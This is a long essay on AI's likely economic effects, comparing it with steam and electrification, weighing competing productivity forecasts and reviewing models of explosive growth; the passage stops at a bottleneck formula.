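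AI has also prompted other inventions, such as coding assistants, new search tools and specialised chips. Survey estimates of how widely it has spread differ. Jeffrey Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau, while about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries, in which 69% of businesses reported using AI. Much of the gap probably arises because the Census Bureau counts every firm equally and most firms are tiny.

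Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI appears to have all three marks of a general-purpose technology, and the evidence supports this conclusion. But steam also had all three and added almost nothing to growth for seventy years, so the marks do not show how much a technology will contribute, or when.

### How little steam added at first

Crafts estimated steam's contribution to growth by growth accounting, the method economists use to calculate total factor productivity. He multiplied the growth of steam power per worker by the share of national income that came from steam engines, then added what users saved as steam power became cheaper. Between 1850 and 1870, for example, steam power per worker grew by 5.2% a year and income from steam engines was 1.2% of national income, which gives 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. Cheaper steam power added 0.06 points and railways 0.26, for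 a total of 0.38.

The table gives his results for Britain, with computing and telecommunications in the United States for comparison.

| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth in labour productivity (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| Steam | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| Steam | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| Steam | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computing | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
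| Computing | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| Computing | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Compounded, these rates mean that steam raised British output per worker by about 1% in its first seventy years and by about 23% over the full 150 years. Its strongest effect came about eighty years after James Watt's engine.

The delay was partly technical. Watt's engine worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so water power stayed competitive in many places. High-pressure engines were not profitable in textile mills until engineers developed a better boiler in the early 1840s. In 1830 steam engines made up only about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock, and even in 1870 mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power.

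These estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as the larger industrial towns that steam made possible. Crafts thinks such benefits were negligible before 1850 and may have been considerable afterwards. Including them would raise steam's total contribution but make the gains come even later. The American figures for computing are also too high by a little less than 0.2 percentage points a year, because US statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality. Even so, computing contributed more in every period than steam did at its peak.

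### Rebuilding factories around the electric motor

Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity, although the technology was good from the start. In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned iron shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the whole system turned all day however many machines were in use, and how one breakdown could stop an entire factory.

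American manufacturers first used electric motors to drive machinery around 1883, but most replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In a Connecticut textile mill in the 1890s, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Eventually they gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. They no longer needed shafts and could place machines in the order the work passed through the factory.

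Electric motors provided about 5% of the power for driving machinery in American factories in 1899, 11% in 1904 and 78% in 1929. Output per hour in manufacturing grew by about 1.1% a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.6% a year over the next decade, calculated from index numbers that Devine reproduces. Output per unit of capital had halved since 1879, but rose by half during the 1920s. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), the economic historian Paul David associates the surge in productivity with unit drive rather than with electricity as such.

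Factory owners had good reasons to wait before switching to electricity. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's earlier work, which attributes the delay to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". An owner whose steam-powered factory worked well would lose money by replacing it, even with a better electric one.

There is also a mathematical reason for late gains. Suppose a technology saves a fraction s of costs wherever firms use it, and f is the share of production that uses it. Average cost is then 1 − sf, and productivity grows at this rate:

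growth = s × (yearly rise in f) ÷ (1 − sf)

If adoption follows a symmetrical S-curve, f rises fastest at one half. The divisor is still shrinking then, so productivity growth peaks a little later. David notes that American factories passed the halfway mark around the time of the 1920s surge.

David originally compared computers to dynamos, the early electric generators, to explain a puzzle the economist Robert Solow had described in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David thought it was too early for disappointment, and he was right, at least for a while. American labour productivity growth rose from 1.5% a year in 1991–95 to 2.4% in 1996–2001. But he also warned that people could not use the resemblance to predict the path of a new technology, because that path depends on choices people have yet to make.

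Some AI forecasters ignore this warning. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put the lag for electricity at about thirty years. They count from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, so they expect AI's effects within the next few years. Someone who counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would expect them in the 2050s. Forecasters cannot use the lag to date the gains because people disagree about when AI began.

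### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* that firms adopting a general-purpose technology have to redesign procedures, retrain staff and develop new products. This work creates valuable assets, but national accounts count few of them as investment.

Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells 100 units a year, then moves ten people from production to redesigning its work around AI. It now sells 90 units with the same staff, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. If statisticians had counted the redesign as ten units of investment, they would have recorded no fall. Two years later the redesign is finished, all 100 people are back in production, and the firm sells 112 units. Measured productivity is now 24% above its low point, but some of that gain is a return on the earlier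 redesign work. Over time, the error in measured productivity follows a J-shaped curve, dipping and then rising.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden investment from share prices. If a company spends a million dollars on computers and its market value rises by three million, they infer that investors value the accompanying training, procedures and similar assets at two million. They found large effects for software and smaller ones for computer hardware. After adjustment, American total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, so the official figures understated annual growth by about 0.3 percentage points between those dates. The effects of AI were small but growing when they wrote.

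The J-curve is a good explanation of why a useful technology can look useless for a time, but it can also be used to excuse a useless one, which would produce the same flat statistics. Share prices are the main way to distinguish the two cases, and they are least reliable during a boom, when investors may be paying for profits that never come. If AI has a J-curve, it comes from the time that ordinary firms spend working out how to use it. The hundreds of billions of dollars now going into data centres are not part of this hidden investment, because statisticians can count buildings and chips.

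### One formula, two answers

To estimate AI's effect before it appears in the statistics, economists often use a formula based on a theorem by Charles Hulten. If something becomes cheaper to produce, the economy gains roughly the saving multiplied by that thing's share of GDP:

gain in total factor productivity = share of GDP from tasks that AI takes on × average cost saving in those tasks

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI would affect tasks accounting for 4.6% of GDP within ten years and cut the cost of those tasks by an average of 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel, also in 2024, used the same formula and got 6.8%, or 0.68 points a year.

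Acemoglu gets 4.6% by multiplying the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect (20%) by the share of those tasks in which using it would be profitable (23%). He gets 14.4% by multiplying the saving on labour (27%) by labour's share of costs in those tasks (53.5%). The last column below shows what his ten-year gain would have been if he had replaced only the input in that row with his rivals' figure.

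| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's gain with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP from tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks in which AI pays | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four together | 0.66% | 6.8% | 6.8% |

The tenfold gap comes from multiplying three moderately more optimistic judgements, of which the share of tasks matters most. Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year from the inputs they consider defensible. Their second method assumes that AI will raise growth as much as earlier technologies did. This gives an extra 0.8 points a year based on the American computing boom, or 1.3 based on the electrification of Europe in the 1920s. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) report that most of the recent predictions for labour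 productivity lie between 0.1 points and about 1 point a year.

Acemoglu estimates that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, several times what steam added in any year before 1830. If he is right, AI's early contribution will be larger than steam's was, although people often cite his estimate as proof that AI will not matter much.

### Inputs that AI has overtaken

The 23% was the weakest of Acemoglu's inputs even in 2024. It comes from a study of computer vision that estimated the share of tasks in which American firms could profitably use the technology at then-current costs. Using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will not get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel take their 50% from the same study, assuming that computing costs fall by 22% a year. In the study's fastest scenario, costs halve every year and the share reaches about 80% after ten years. If models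 become three times as efficient each year, the cost of a given level of performance falls even faster, by two-thirds a year. Companies' bills fall more slowly because many switch to the newest and most expensive models, but a forecast based on fixed costs is still out of date.

Acemoglu's 27% estimate of the saving on labour is also out of date for some kinds of work. It averages two experiments in which early AI assistants helped people do their work, raising the productivity of customer service staff by 14% and of people doing writing tasks by 40%. The agents of 2026 can do some tasks on their own. In October, OpenAI's agents did so with nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them. When an agent succeeds, the employer saves the whole labour cost minus the price of running the agent and checking its work, which can be far more than 27%.

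The share of tasks AI could affect is less certain. Acemoglu's estimate of 20% is based on judgements made in 2023 about language models. AI has since become able to operate software and work for hours at a time, so 20% now looks low. The higher estimate of 60% is probably too high, because it comes from research that counts whole occupations as exposed to AI, including the parts of each job that AI cannot do. AI's new ability to prove famous theorems would barely change either estimate, since mathematical research is a tiny part of GDP.

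In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, an Anthropic Institute working paper, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) offer newer inputs for the six years to 2030. In their "substantial" scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks, firms use it in 40% of cases, and it cuts unit costs by about 36%. In their "extreme" scenario, the figures are 50%, 60% and 55%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* converts these scenarios to yearly productivity gains of 0.51 and 2.1 percentage points. The third, "modest" scenario, at 0.12 points, is close to Acemoglu's estimate. The substantial scenario seems the most reasonable on current evidence. AI's abilities already justify higher inputs than Acemoglu's, but few firms use AI intensively enough to support the extreme scenario.

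By the same formula, even if firms used AI for every task in the economy and saved 40% of labour costs on each, the gain would be 0.4 × 0.57, or about 23%. Spread over ten years, that would add roughly 2 percentage points a year to growth, which would double the long-run growth rate of rich countries but fall far short of explosive growth. The formula becomes unreliable for much larger savings because it assumes that each task's share of GDP stays about the same.

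The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the formula omits AI's most important effect, its effect on research. The essay argues that even a mild change, such as more use of computing in more scientific fields, could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research, but they say so and call their estimate a lower bound for that reason. The objection is fair against any claim that 0.66% is AI's total effect, but the formula is still useful for estimating what AI can save in existing work.

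### Investment, adoption and productivity in 2026

Carollo and colleagues provide the best overview of AI's effects on the American economy so far. Spending on data centres has climbed sharply, pushing up the prices of memory chips and other parts. Software prices have also risen, and the increases have been large enough to raise headline inflation. Use of AI is growing rapidly, but most firms use it lightly or not at all. Its effects on the labour market appear small and mixed.

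They also judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small. American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but most of the rise seems to have begun before firms adopted generative AI. They completed most of this analysis in June 2026, before the autumn's mathematical results and the newest models. An update would probably not change the finding much, because even an impressive model has to spread through thousands of firms before it affects national statistics.

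Small measured effects do not settle the dispute between the two 2024 estimates. An extra 0.07 points a year would be too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity. An extra 0.68 points would eventually be detectable, but could easily be missed in two or three years of data, particularly if adoption has only just begun. The data are evidence against the expectation that AI would transform the whole economy as soon as it became good at office work.

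Firms report larger benefits from AI than the statistics show. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed American executives, found that adoption was widespread but shallow. Executives reported gains and expected larger ones, especially in finance and highly skilled services, but measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived. Managers may be overestimating the benefits of something they chose to buy. Better products may also take time to bring in more revenue, since the gains came mainly from innovation and increased demand, and less from cutting costs. Acemoglu's formula counts only cost savings, so it would leave out most of these gains.

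### The cost of checking

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) expects AI's productivity gains to stay small even after firms have had time to adapt. Computers made it faster to calculate and to find information, and people could rely on the result. A spreadsheet could contain a wrong number, but it did not make mistakes in arithmetic. AI produces text, code and analysis that can be wrong and still look convincing, so someone with expertise has to check it, a burden Frey calls the verification tax.

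If a lawyer needs ten hours to write a report, AI may be able to draft it in a few minutes, but the lawyer still has to check the draft. If checking takes four hours, the lawyer is two and a half times as productive, and faster drafting won't raise that figure. If checking takes ten hours, there is no gain. Frey cites the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed a court motion containing fabricated citations that opposing lawyers discovered. He also worries that firms will hire fewer juniors and so end up with fewer experts who can check the work.

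Frey is right that checking limits the gains, but some of his evidence is out of date. He cites a trial in which experienced programmers took about 19% longer when they used AI tools from early 2025. The best models can now complete software tasks more than twenty times as long as those tools could. He also cites American productivity growth at the end of 2025, which was 1.8% on the headline measure but 0.2% after adjusting for how hard people and machines were being run, though this is one year's figure in a series that varies a lot.

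Checking is also easier in some fields than in others. Mathematicians can have a computer verify a proof written in Lean, and programmers can run tests. Doctors and lawyers have no equivalent, and they are responsible for the consequences of a mistake. Frey therefore wants better audit trails and clearer standards for how much checking is enough. His argument is convincing for these professions, but it doesn't show that AI will raise productivity less than computers did, because computers had bottlenecks too. David describes how companies in the 1980s added personal computers to their mainframes without changing how they worked, so many of the new machines were little more than terminals. Productivity growth still rose in the following decade.

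### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an influential case for slow change in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and spreading those products through society. New methods can be invented very quickly, but they expect the spread of products to take decades because it depends on people and institutions.

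Narayanan and Kapoor's argument can hold even if AI is very capable. Before a hospital could rely on a model that diagnosed illness better than any doctor, researchers would have to test it on patients, regulators approve it, insurers decide who pays for its mistakes, and staff reorganise their work. Much of what the hospital needs to know is not written down, so it can learn only by using the model, and it has to go slowly because mistakes hurt people. A more intelligent model would shorten few of these steps. AI's success in mathematics is weak evidence against this view, because proofs do not need regulatory approval and a wrong proof harms nobody. In 2026, economists found rapid progress in the laboratories but shallow use elsewhere, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

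The view risks becoming impossible to refute, since its supporters can explain any delay as normal. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) suggests a test. AI is following the pattern of earlier technologies if labour markets, schools and legal systems adapt to it within years, but not if it overwhelms them within months. By that standard, AI still looked normal in most of the economy at the end of 2026.

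The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI may speed up its own adoption. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's old records, explain new procedures to staff and do some of the checking, whereas a dynamo could not redesign the factory around it. AI also runs on computers and networks that most firms already own, so few of them have to scrap working equipment. New firms can avoid reorganisation by building their procedures around AI from the start.

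The adoption figures give this reply some support. Allen reports that the share of American firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. The share was 18% at the end of 2025, and if it kept growing at that pace, it would pass half by the end of 2027. Electric motors took about sixteen years to go from 11% of factory power to half. The comparison exaggerates AI's lead, because a firm counts as an adopter even if it uses AI very little, whereas the figures for motors measure how much of the power they supplied. Growth also tends to slow as a technology reaches more reluctant users.

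AI cannot remove every delay. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* cites economists who pointed out that power plants, data centres and robotic factories take many years to build, and that businesses need time to integrate new tools. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right that adoption will take decades in hospitals and heavy industry. That seems too long for software, marketing or accounting, where mistakes do less harm and the work already happens on a computer.

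However, faster adoption would not make the eventual gain larger. If firms achieved Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% gain in five years instead of ten, productivity would grow by an extra 1.3 percentage points a year, but only for those five years. Aghion and Bunel expect the boost from automating existing work to end once the whole economy has adopted AI. They think growth could stay higher permanently only if AI also helps produce new ideas.

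## AI as the start of a faster era of economic growth

If AI does help produce new ideas, it could be compared not just to electricity but, much more boldly, to the shifts from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. After each shift, the world economy grew many times faster than before. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asks whether another such shift is coming and finds that output might then double in weeks.

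### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. He modelled history as a few eras of steady exponential growth, each faster than the last. The table shows his preferred version from the paper's 2000 revision. Its first row describes the size of the largest animal brains, because he thinks economic growth could not begin until a brain was as big as a human's.

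| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | 16 |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold | 9.2 by 2000 |

If the next era were faster by one of these three factors, the world economy would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. If it doubled every two weeks, it would grow 67-million-fold in a year. Hanson called the estimate "remarkably precise", but it is based on only three speed-ups, one of which compares brains with economies rather than one kind of economy with another.

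The forecast also depends on whether the Industrial Revolution counts as one step or two. Another version of the model, which fits the data almost as well, splits it in two. Output doubles every 58 years from the eighteenth century and every 15 years from the early twentieth, so growth speeds up only about 15-fold at the first step and 4-fold at the second. The next doubling time could then be anything from under three weeks to four years. A four-year doubling time means growth of 19% a year, which is below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

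The preferred version has matched actual growth poorly since 2000. It has the industrial era overtaking the farming era in 2020, and its formula gives a growth rate of nearly 6% for that year, halfway between the two eras' rates. World output grows by about 3% a year. The two-week forecast starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years, but world output has never doubled that quickly.

Hanson used rounder numbers in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*. He put the two economic speed-ups at 250-fold and 60-fold and expected the next era's doubling time to be between a week and a month. Dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, so he seems to have started from the faster 6.3-year figure again. He was less sure when the next era would begin. The industrial era had already gone through more doublings than the foraging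 or farming eras, which would make the next era overdue, but a comparison with brain growth suggested a date around 2075.

Hanson had an economic reason for expecting AI to cause faster growth. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, while farming, mining, energy and transport each account for a small percentage of the economy, so even a spectacular advance in one of them would barely change the total. Machines that could do most human mental work would affect every industry at once, and factories could make them much faster than parents and schools can raise people.

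### More people, more ideas

Other economists see one long acceleration in the same record. In 1993 Michael Kremer explained it as a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, those ideas improve technology, which produces more food, and more food supports more people. This is possible because everyone can use the same idea at once, which is not true of land.

The wage formula for medieval England shows how the loop works. If population growth keeps wages at subsistence level, technology has to rise in proportion to L^α, where L is the number of workers and α measures how much production depends on land. Population then grows 1/α times as fast as technology. If technology grows at a rate of g × L, because each person contributes ideas, the result is:

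population growth rate = (g/α) × L

A population twice as large therefore grows at twice the rate, which is hyperbolic growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of population estimates. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they seem to have picked as a joke. The world had a little over 8 billion people on that date.

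David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, applies the loop to output. His example economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Investment then adds one unit to every input. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. If investment next adds 4 units to every input, each rises from 2 to 6 and output reaches 36. Another round takes output to 1,764, so the economy has grown 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold.

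For his technical paper, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a random version of the loop to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Leaving out a small term for decay, the equation is:

growth rate = s × Y^B + random shocks

Y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. Growth is exponential if B is zero, but if B is above zero, output tends towards infinity at a finite date. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of the world economy raises its growth rate by about 46%.

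The shocks represent events such as plagues and lucky inventions, and they greatly affect when the economy takes off. In one simulated history starting in 10,000 BCE, it took off by 3000 BCE, while in others it had still not taken off by 5000 CE. In simulations that start from the actual output of 2019, nearly every path goes to infinity, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either way. Using different selections of the data moved the median to 2041 or 2060.

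Roodman does not expect infinite output, because inventions take time to spread and production needs energy and materials. When he added natural resources that production uses up, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than it has appeared over the past two centuries, and could grow much faster or collapse.

### Why the acceleration stopped

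Kremer's loop continues only if extra output leads to extra people. That stopped happening as families became richer and chose to have fewer children. Women had about five children on average in the early 1950s and two and a half in the late 2010s. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the loop and its later failure explain both ten thousand years of acceleration and 150 years of steady growth in the leading economies.

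The explanation assumes that research needs people. In Roodman's small example, output would keep accelerating even if the workforce never grew, because the economy can turn output directly into technology. If real research worked like that, falling birth rates would not have stopped the acceleration.

AI could restore the link between higher output and a larger workforce. Richer parents tend to want fewer children, but a company that earns more can build more machines and has no reason to want fewer. Davidson finds that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour very effectively, because more capital then produces more output, which pays for more capital.

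The number of AI workers is already growing much faster than any human population could. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that developers could run 25 times as many copies of a model of a given ability each year, because running costs fall about tenfold and the supply of chips for running models grows 2.5-fold. The human research workforce grows by at most 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade once AI contributes about as much to research as people do.

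### Robots that build robots

Faster research alone would not build houses or power stations. Even AI depends on physical industry, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think the largest training runs can grow only about 10,000-fold more before reaching limits such as power supply. They still expect explosive industrial growth to follow the acceleration in research.

That would require robots able to build and run factories that make more robots, along with the chips and solar panels they need. The speed of this loop depends mainly on how long a robot takes to earn back its cost, including its share of the factory and power supply. Before compounding within the year:

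growth rate = (share of earnings reinvested ÷ years to earn back the cost) − share of robots that wear out each year

Suppose owners reinvest half of what the robots earn and a tenth of the robots wear out each year. If a robot earns back its cost in two years, the robot economy grows by 15% a year. If it takes one year, growth is 40%, which is explosive, and if it takes three months, growth is 190%. For output to double every two weeks, as in Hanson's forecast, a robot would have to earn back its cost in about ten days. Today's robots cannot reproduce themselves at any speed, because people still do most of the work of building them.

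Growth this fast would soon run into limits on energy. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much. Energy use would reach that level in less than thirteen years if it doubled every year, and in about six months if it doubled every two weeks. An economy could get more value from each unit of energy, or collect sunlight in space, but even Hanson expects a faster era to reach physical limits within a few decades.

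Robots also need land and minerals, which they cannot manufacture. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that forecasts like Davidson's depend on a precise assumption, because growth eventually slows if doubling the machines falls even slightly short of doubling output. The objection is strong if technology stands still, but in one of Roodman's models, where fixed natural resources have a weight of a tenth in production, improving technology still makes growth explode. To prevent that, ideas would have to get harder to find much faster than American data suggest they do.

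### What the ancient record can show

The claim that history points to a faster era depends on what happened as far back as 5000 BCE, although the calculations about robots do not. Ben Garfinkel (2020) examined the historical data in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and found most of it extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates Kremer and Roodman both used, wrote in their own defence, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman estimated output for 10,000 BCE by multiplying their population figure by an assumed income of $400 a year.

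The AI researcher Paul Christiano, discussing the essay with Garfinkel, showed that the evidence that growth sped up between the start of farming and the start of industry depends heavily on the population in the year 1. If the population grew fivefold between then and 1700, growth at the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it 13,000-fold. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the population only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a believable hundredfold increase over the earlier period, and most of the evidence for a speed-up disappears.

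Garfinkel thinks a single jump in growth during the centuries around the Industrial Revolution fits the record at least as well as a long acceleration. When he fitted an equation like Roodman's to population estimates up to 1700, B came out between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, the value for exponential growth, so growth could have been exponential until then. He also doubts that one equation can describe foraging, farming and industrial economies. Taken literally, Kremer's theory could imply that a world with today's population but Stone Age technology would soon be growing faster than ours. English productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600, which also looks more like a late start than a long acceleration, though England was only a small part of the world.

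Roodman replies that his results hold even if the data contain large errors. He lowered and then raised all his output figures by their margins of error, which change the oldest ones by a factor of 2.7. B moved only to 0.49 or 0.62, and the median date for infinite output stayed between 2043 and 2050. But this test moves all the ancient figures in the same direction, and an error in just one of them, such as the population in the year 1, could change the results more.

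Christiano mainly replies that the data after 1500, which are better, show growth speeding up continuously. He also objects that a model with separate eras should fit better because it has more parameters. In Hanson's paper, the average error is under 2% for the models with separate eras and 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, but each of the era models has eight parameters. Garfinkel answers that a jump lasting several centuries would look like continuous acceleration while it was happening. Maize and potatoes from the Americas also raised the population of the Old World after 1500, and that could happen only once.

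Kremer had some evidence that does not depend on ancient population figures. Rising seas cut several regions off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, technology was most advanced in Eurasia and Africa, then the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, the same order as their size. This supports the idea that larger populations invent more, but the comparison covers few regions, and they also differed in their crops and animals.

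### Slower growth since the 1960s

Recent growth is a bigger problem for the theory of smooth acceleration, because the data are good. When Roodman gave his model only the data from before each date it was predicting, it underestimated output in 1820, 1870 and 1913, then repeatedly overestimated it from 1990 onwards. The world economy grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and was almost nine times as large by 2019. By Roodman's formula, that increase in size should have raised growth above 15% a year, but growth fell to about 3%. The Slate Star Codex post *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* describes this change.

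A reader commenting on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* thought any model of early growth would naturally fit the past and then stop working. Defenders of the model can reply that falling birth rates broke the feedback loop between population and economic growth, and that AI could repair it. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the forecast depend on whether machines can replace workers rather than on extending a trend that ended two generations ago.

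AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that if growth comes in eras, it may stay slower than a smooth acceleration would predict until a new era arrives, perhaps with a large jump. Steady growth since the 1960s fits the pattern of eras better than smooth acceleration. Holden Karnofsky writes in *A note on historical economic growth* that if industry was a new kind of growth, there may be another, still faster kind. Garfinkel thinks that if the growth rate has jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50%. But that estimate is not limited to any period, and two jumps in ten thousand years give little reason to expect a third this century.

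### How the argument differs from Kurzweil's

Kurzweil's countdown chart also shows history speeding up, but its points are milestones that somebody chose. Kremer, Hanson and Roodman use population and output, which historians can at least try to measure. Kurzweil bases his dates on the price of computing, whereas Hanson treats cheap computing as only one reason why machine workers would multiply quickly. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson points out that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, while computers improved enormously. He argues that growth will speed up when machines can replace people in most work.

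Hanson's forecast requires only that machines match people at most important mental tasks and that factories can produce them in large numbers. The machines would not need to be more intelligent than people, and nobody would have to merge with them. Like Kurzweil, Hanson expected engineers to make them by copying human brains, but his forecast does not depend on that method. If computing stopped getting cheaper, Kurzweil's dates would slip, but robots that earned back their cost within a year could still start a new era of growth.

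## What economic models need for explosive growth

Robots that earn back their cost within a year can bring explosive growth only if they can do most of the work that now needs people. Growth explodes in some economic models and barely rises in others, often because the models use different values for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

### Nordhaus's six tests

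William Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that computing was about to make growth accelerate without limit, which he called an economic singularity. He found that whether this happens depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical run of his model, in which the number of workers stays fixed, capital becomes 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, firms respond to better capital by using so much more of it that its share of income rises. Growth then accelerates even though innovation does not.

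A rough calculation shows why. If the capital stock keeps pace with output and the workforce stays fixed:

growth = 10% × capital's share of income ÷ labour's share of income

Growth is 5% a year when capital earns a third of income, 10% when it earns half, 20% at two-thirds and 30% at three-quarters. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 1, capital's share of income falls as capital improves, and growth fades.

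Nordhaus worked out six things that should happen as such a singularity approaches, and checked them against American data.

| Expected sign | What Nordhaus found | Recent data |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It had slowed | Faster than in the 2010s |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Rising slowly | Still rising |
| Prices of capital goods fall faster and faster | Falling slowly outside computing | Memory chips and software became dearer in 2026 |
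| Capital grows faster than output | It had grown slightly more slowly | Unclear, despite the data-centre boom |
| Information technology becomes a larger part of all capital | Rising slowly | Data centres are pushing it up |
| Wage growth speeds up | It had slowed | No clear acceleration |

Four of the six signs pointed away from explosive growth. The other two were changing so slowly that growth would take a century or more to pass 20% a year.

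Only the productivity result may have changed since, and Carollo and colleagues found that most of that improvement began before firms adopted generative AI. Capital's share has kept rising but is still far from 100%. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts it at 33% in American private business in 2000 and 42% in 2023. At that pace it would reach two-thirds, the level that gives 20% growth in the calculation above, in the 2080s.

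The tests are good at showing that an economic singularity had not begun, but they could miss one that starts suddenly. They rely on data from decades when machines could do very little mental work. If AI makes machines much better substitutes for people, the elasticity will rise in a way that past data cannot predict.

### Cheaper computing and the demand for it

Quiggin similarly argued in his 2005 review of Kurzweil that cheaper computing adds little to the economy unless people respond by using much more of it. Suppose computing takes 4% of all spending and its price falls tenfold. If people then use ten times as much, they still spend 4% on it, and the next tenfold fall will be worth as much as the last. If they use only about three times as much, spending drops to 1.3%, and the next fall is worth about a third as much. If this pattern continues, the gains shrink towards zero even though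 the technology is still improving exponentially.

Quiggin's copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as a steamship would have taken to bring one to his great-grandfather. Yet anyone with an internet connection could download many books in minutes.

The record since then supports him only in part. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones as saying that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. The American economy grew by about 2% a year over that period. But people kept finding new uses for information technology, so its share of American GDP has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% since 1985. Spending on computing would have dwindled if demand had responded weakly. Demand like this adds steadily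 to growth without making it explosive.

### How bottleneck tasks limit output

Jones illustrates bottlenecks with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although nearly everything else worked. He calls such parts weak links, and bottleneck tasks play the same role in an economy.

Suppose the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, and AI takes over tasks that account for a share s of costs. If AI does x times as much of those tasks as people did, and the other tasks stay as they were, output is this many times its old level:

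1 ÷ (s/x + 1 − s)

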